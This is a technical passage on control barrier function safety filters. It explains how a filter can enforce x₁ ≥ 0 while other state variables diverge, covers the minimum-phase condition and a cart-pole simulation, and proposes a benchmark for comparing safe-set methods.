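A filter can satisfy its safety condition forever and still ruin the machine. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give a simple example with three state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

The only safety limit is x₁ ≥ 0. The filter enforces it with a high-order barrier, which keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. Adding these two quantities gives 3x₁ + x₂, so that sum is non-negative too, and hence

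ẋ₃ ≥ x₃.

If x₃ starts at 1, it is at least e^t after t seconds, so it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, an ordinary stabilising controller alone brought the system to rest without making x₁ negative. The filter, when added, still intervened because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier allowed, and x₃ then grew without bound.

A looser barrier would help from some starting states but not all. The difference z = x₃ − x₁ follows ż = z + 4x₁, so if x₃ starts above x₁, no controller can keep x₁ non-negative and x₃ bounded. Those states still belong to the maximal safe set because the constraint applies only to x₁. If the engineer also limited x₃ to some range, the maximal set would shrink and exclude them. A larger safe set is therefore better only if the constraints cover every requirement on the system.

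The underlying condition comes from older control theory. Choi and colleagues hold h and its derivatives at steady values that the barrier permits, and ask whether the remaining variables settle or can be made to settle by choosing suitable permitted values. If so, the barrier is *minimum phase*. For a linear system with one control input, this requires the remaining variables to be stable on their own. Replacing +x₃ with −x₃ in the last equation makes them stable, and the filtered system then comes to rest.

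For nonlinear systems, the condition is not enough by itself. In a simulation of a cart that had to keep its pole within 60 degrees of upright, a plain filter kept the pole within the limit but let the cart drift away. Choosing the control to stabilise the cart as well worked only when the barrier's rate constant was high enough. The cart still drifted when the constant was 2 but settled when it was 10. A second motor can also help, because the filter can then stabilise the remaining variables separately. Choi and colleagues assume unlimited controls, and real limits would make stabilisation harder.

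### A comparison that could settle the matter

None of these papers measures set size, violations, performance and computation together. The patching study comes closest but doesn't report how well the quadrotors did their task. The study of training behind filters reports rewards and violations but not the size of either filter's set.

A fair test would start with systems of up to about five state variables, for which a grid-based computation can closely approximate the true safe set. Each method would get the same dynamics, control limits, failure set and disturbance bounds. The test would measure size by the share of truly safe states that the method classifies as safe and the share of unsafe states that it wrongly classifies as safe. It would count violations only in runs that start from truly safe states, and it would use several controllers, including one that drives the system toward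 the boundary. Every state variable would need a limit, so that a run in which x₃ grows without bound counts as a failure.

Measuring performance requires training a policy with each filter in place, since the filter may keep overriding the actions of a policy trained without it. The times for training, verification and each control step would be listed separately, because training can take a week but each control input must be computed in under a second.

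An engineer would then have to repeat the runs with errors in the filter's model, for example with brakes 10% and 20% weaker than the filter assumes. If the larger sets earn more reward and stay as safe as the smaller ones under these errors, they are worth the extra effort. If reward hardly changes once a set covers, say, 80% of the safe states, but violations under weak brakes keep rising with size, the engineer should stop enlarging the set at that point and verify the smaller one.

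A 36-variable robot has far too many variables for a grid, but researchers could still make a partial comparison. If at least one of the competing policies survives a long simulation against strong disturbances from a given state, that state is probably safe. Researchers could pool these states and count how many each method rejects.
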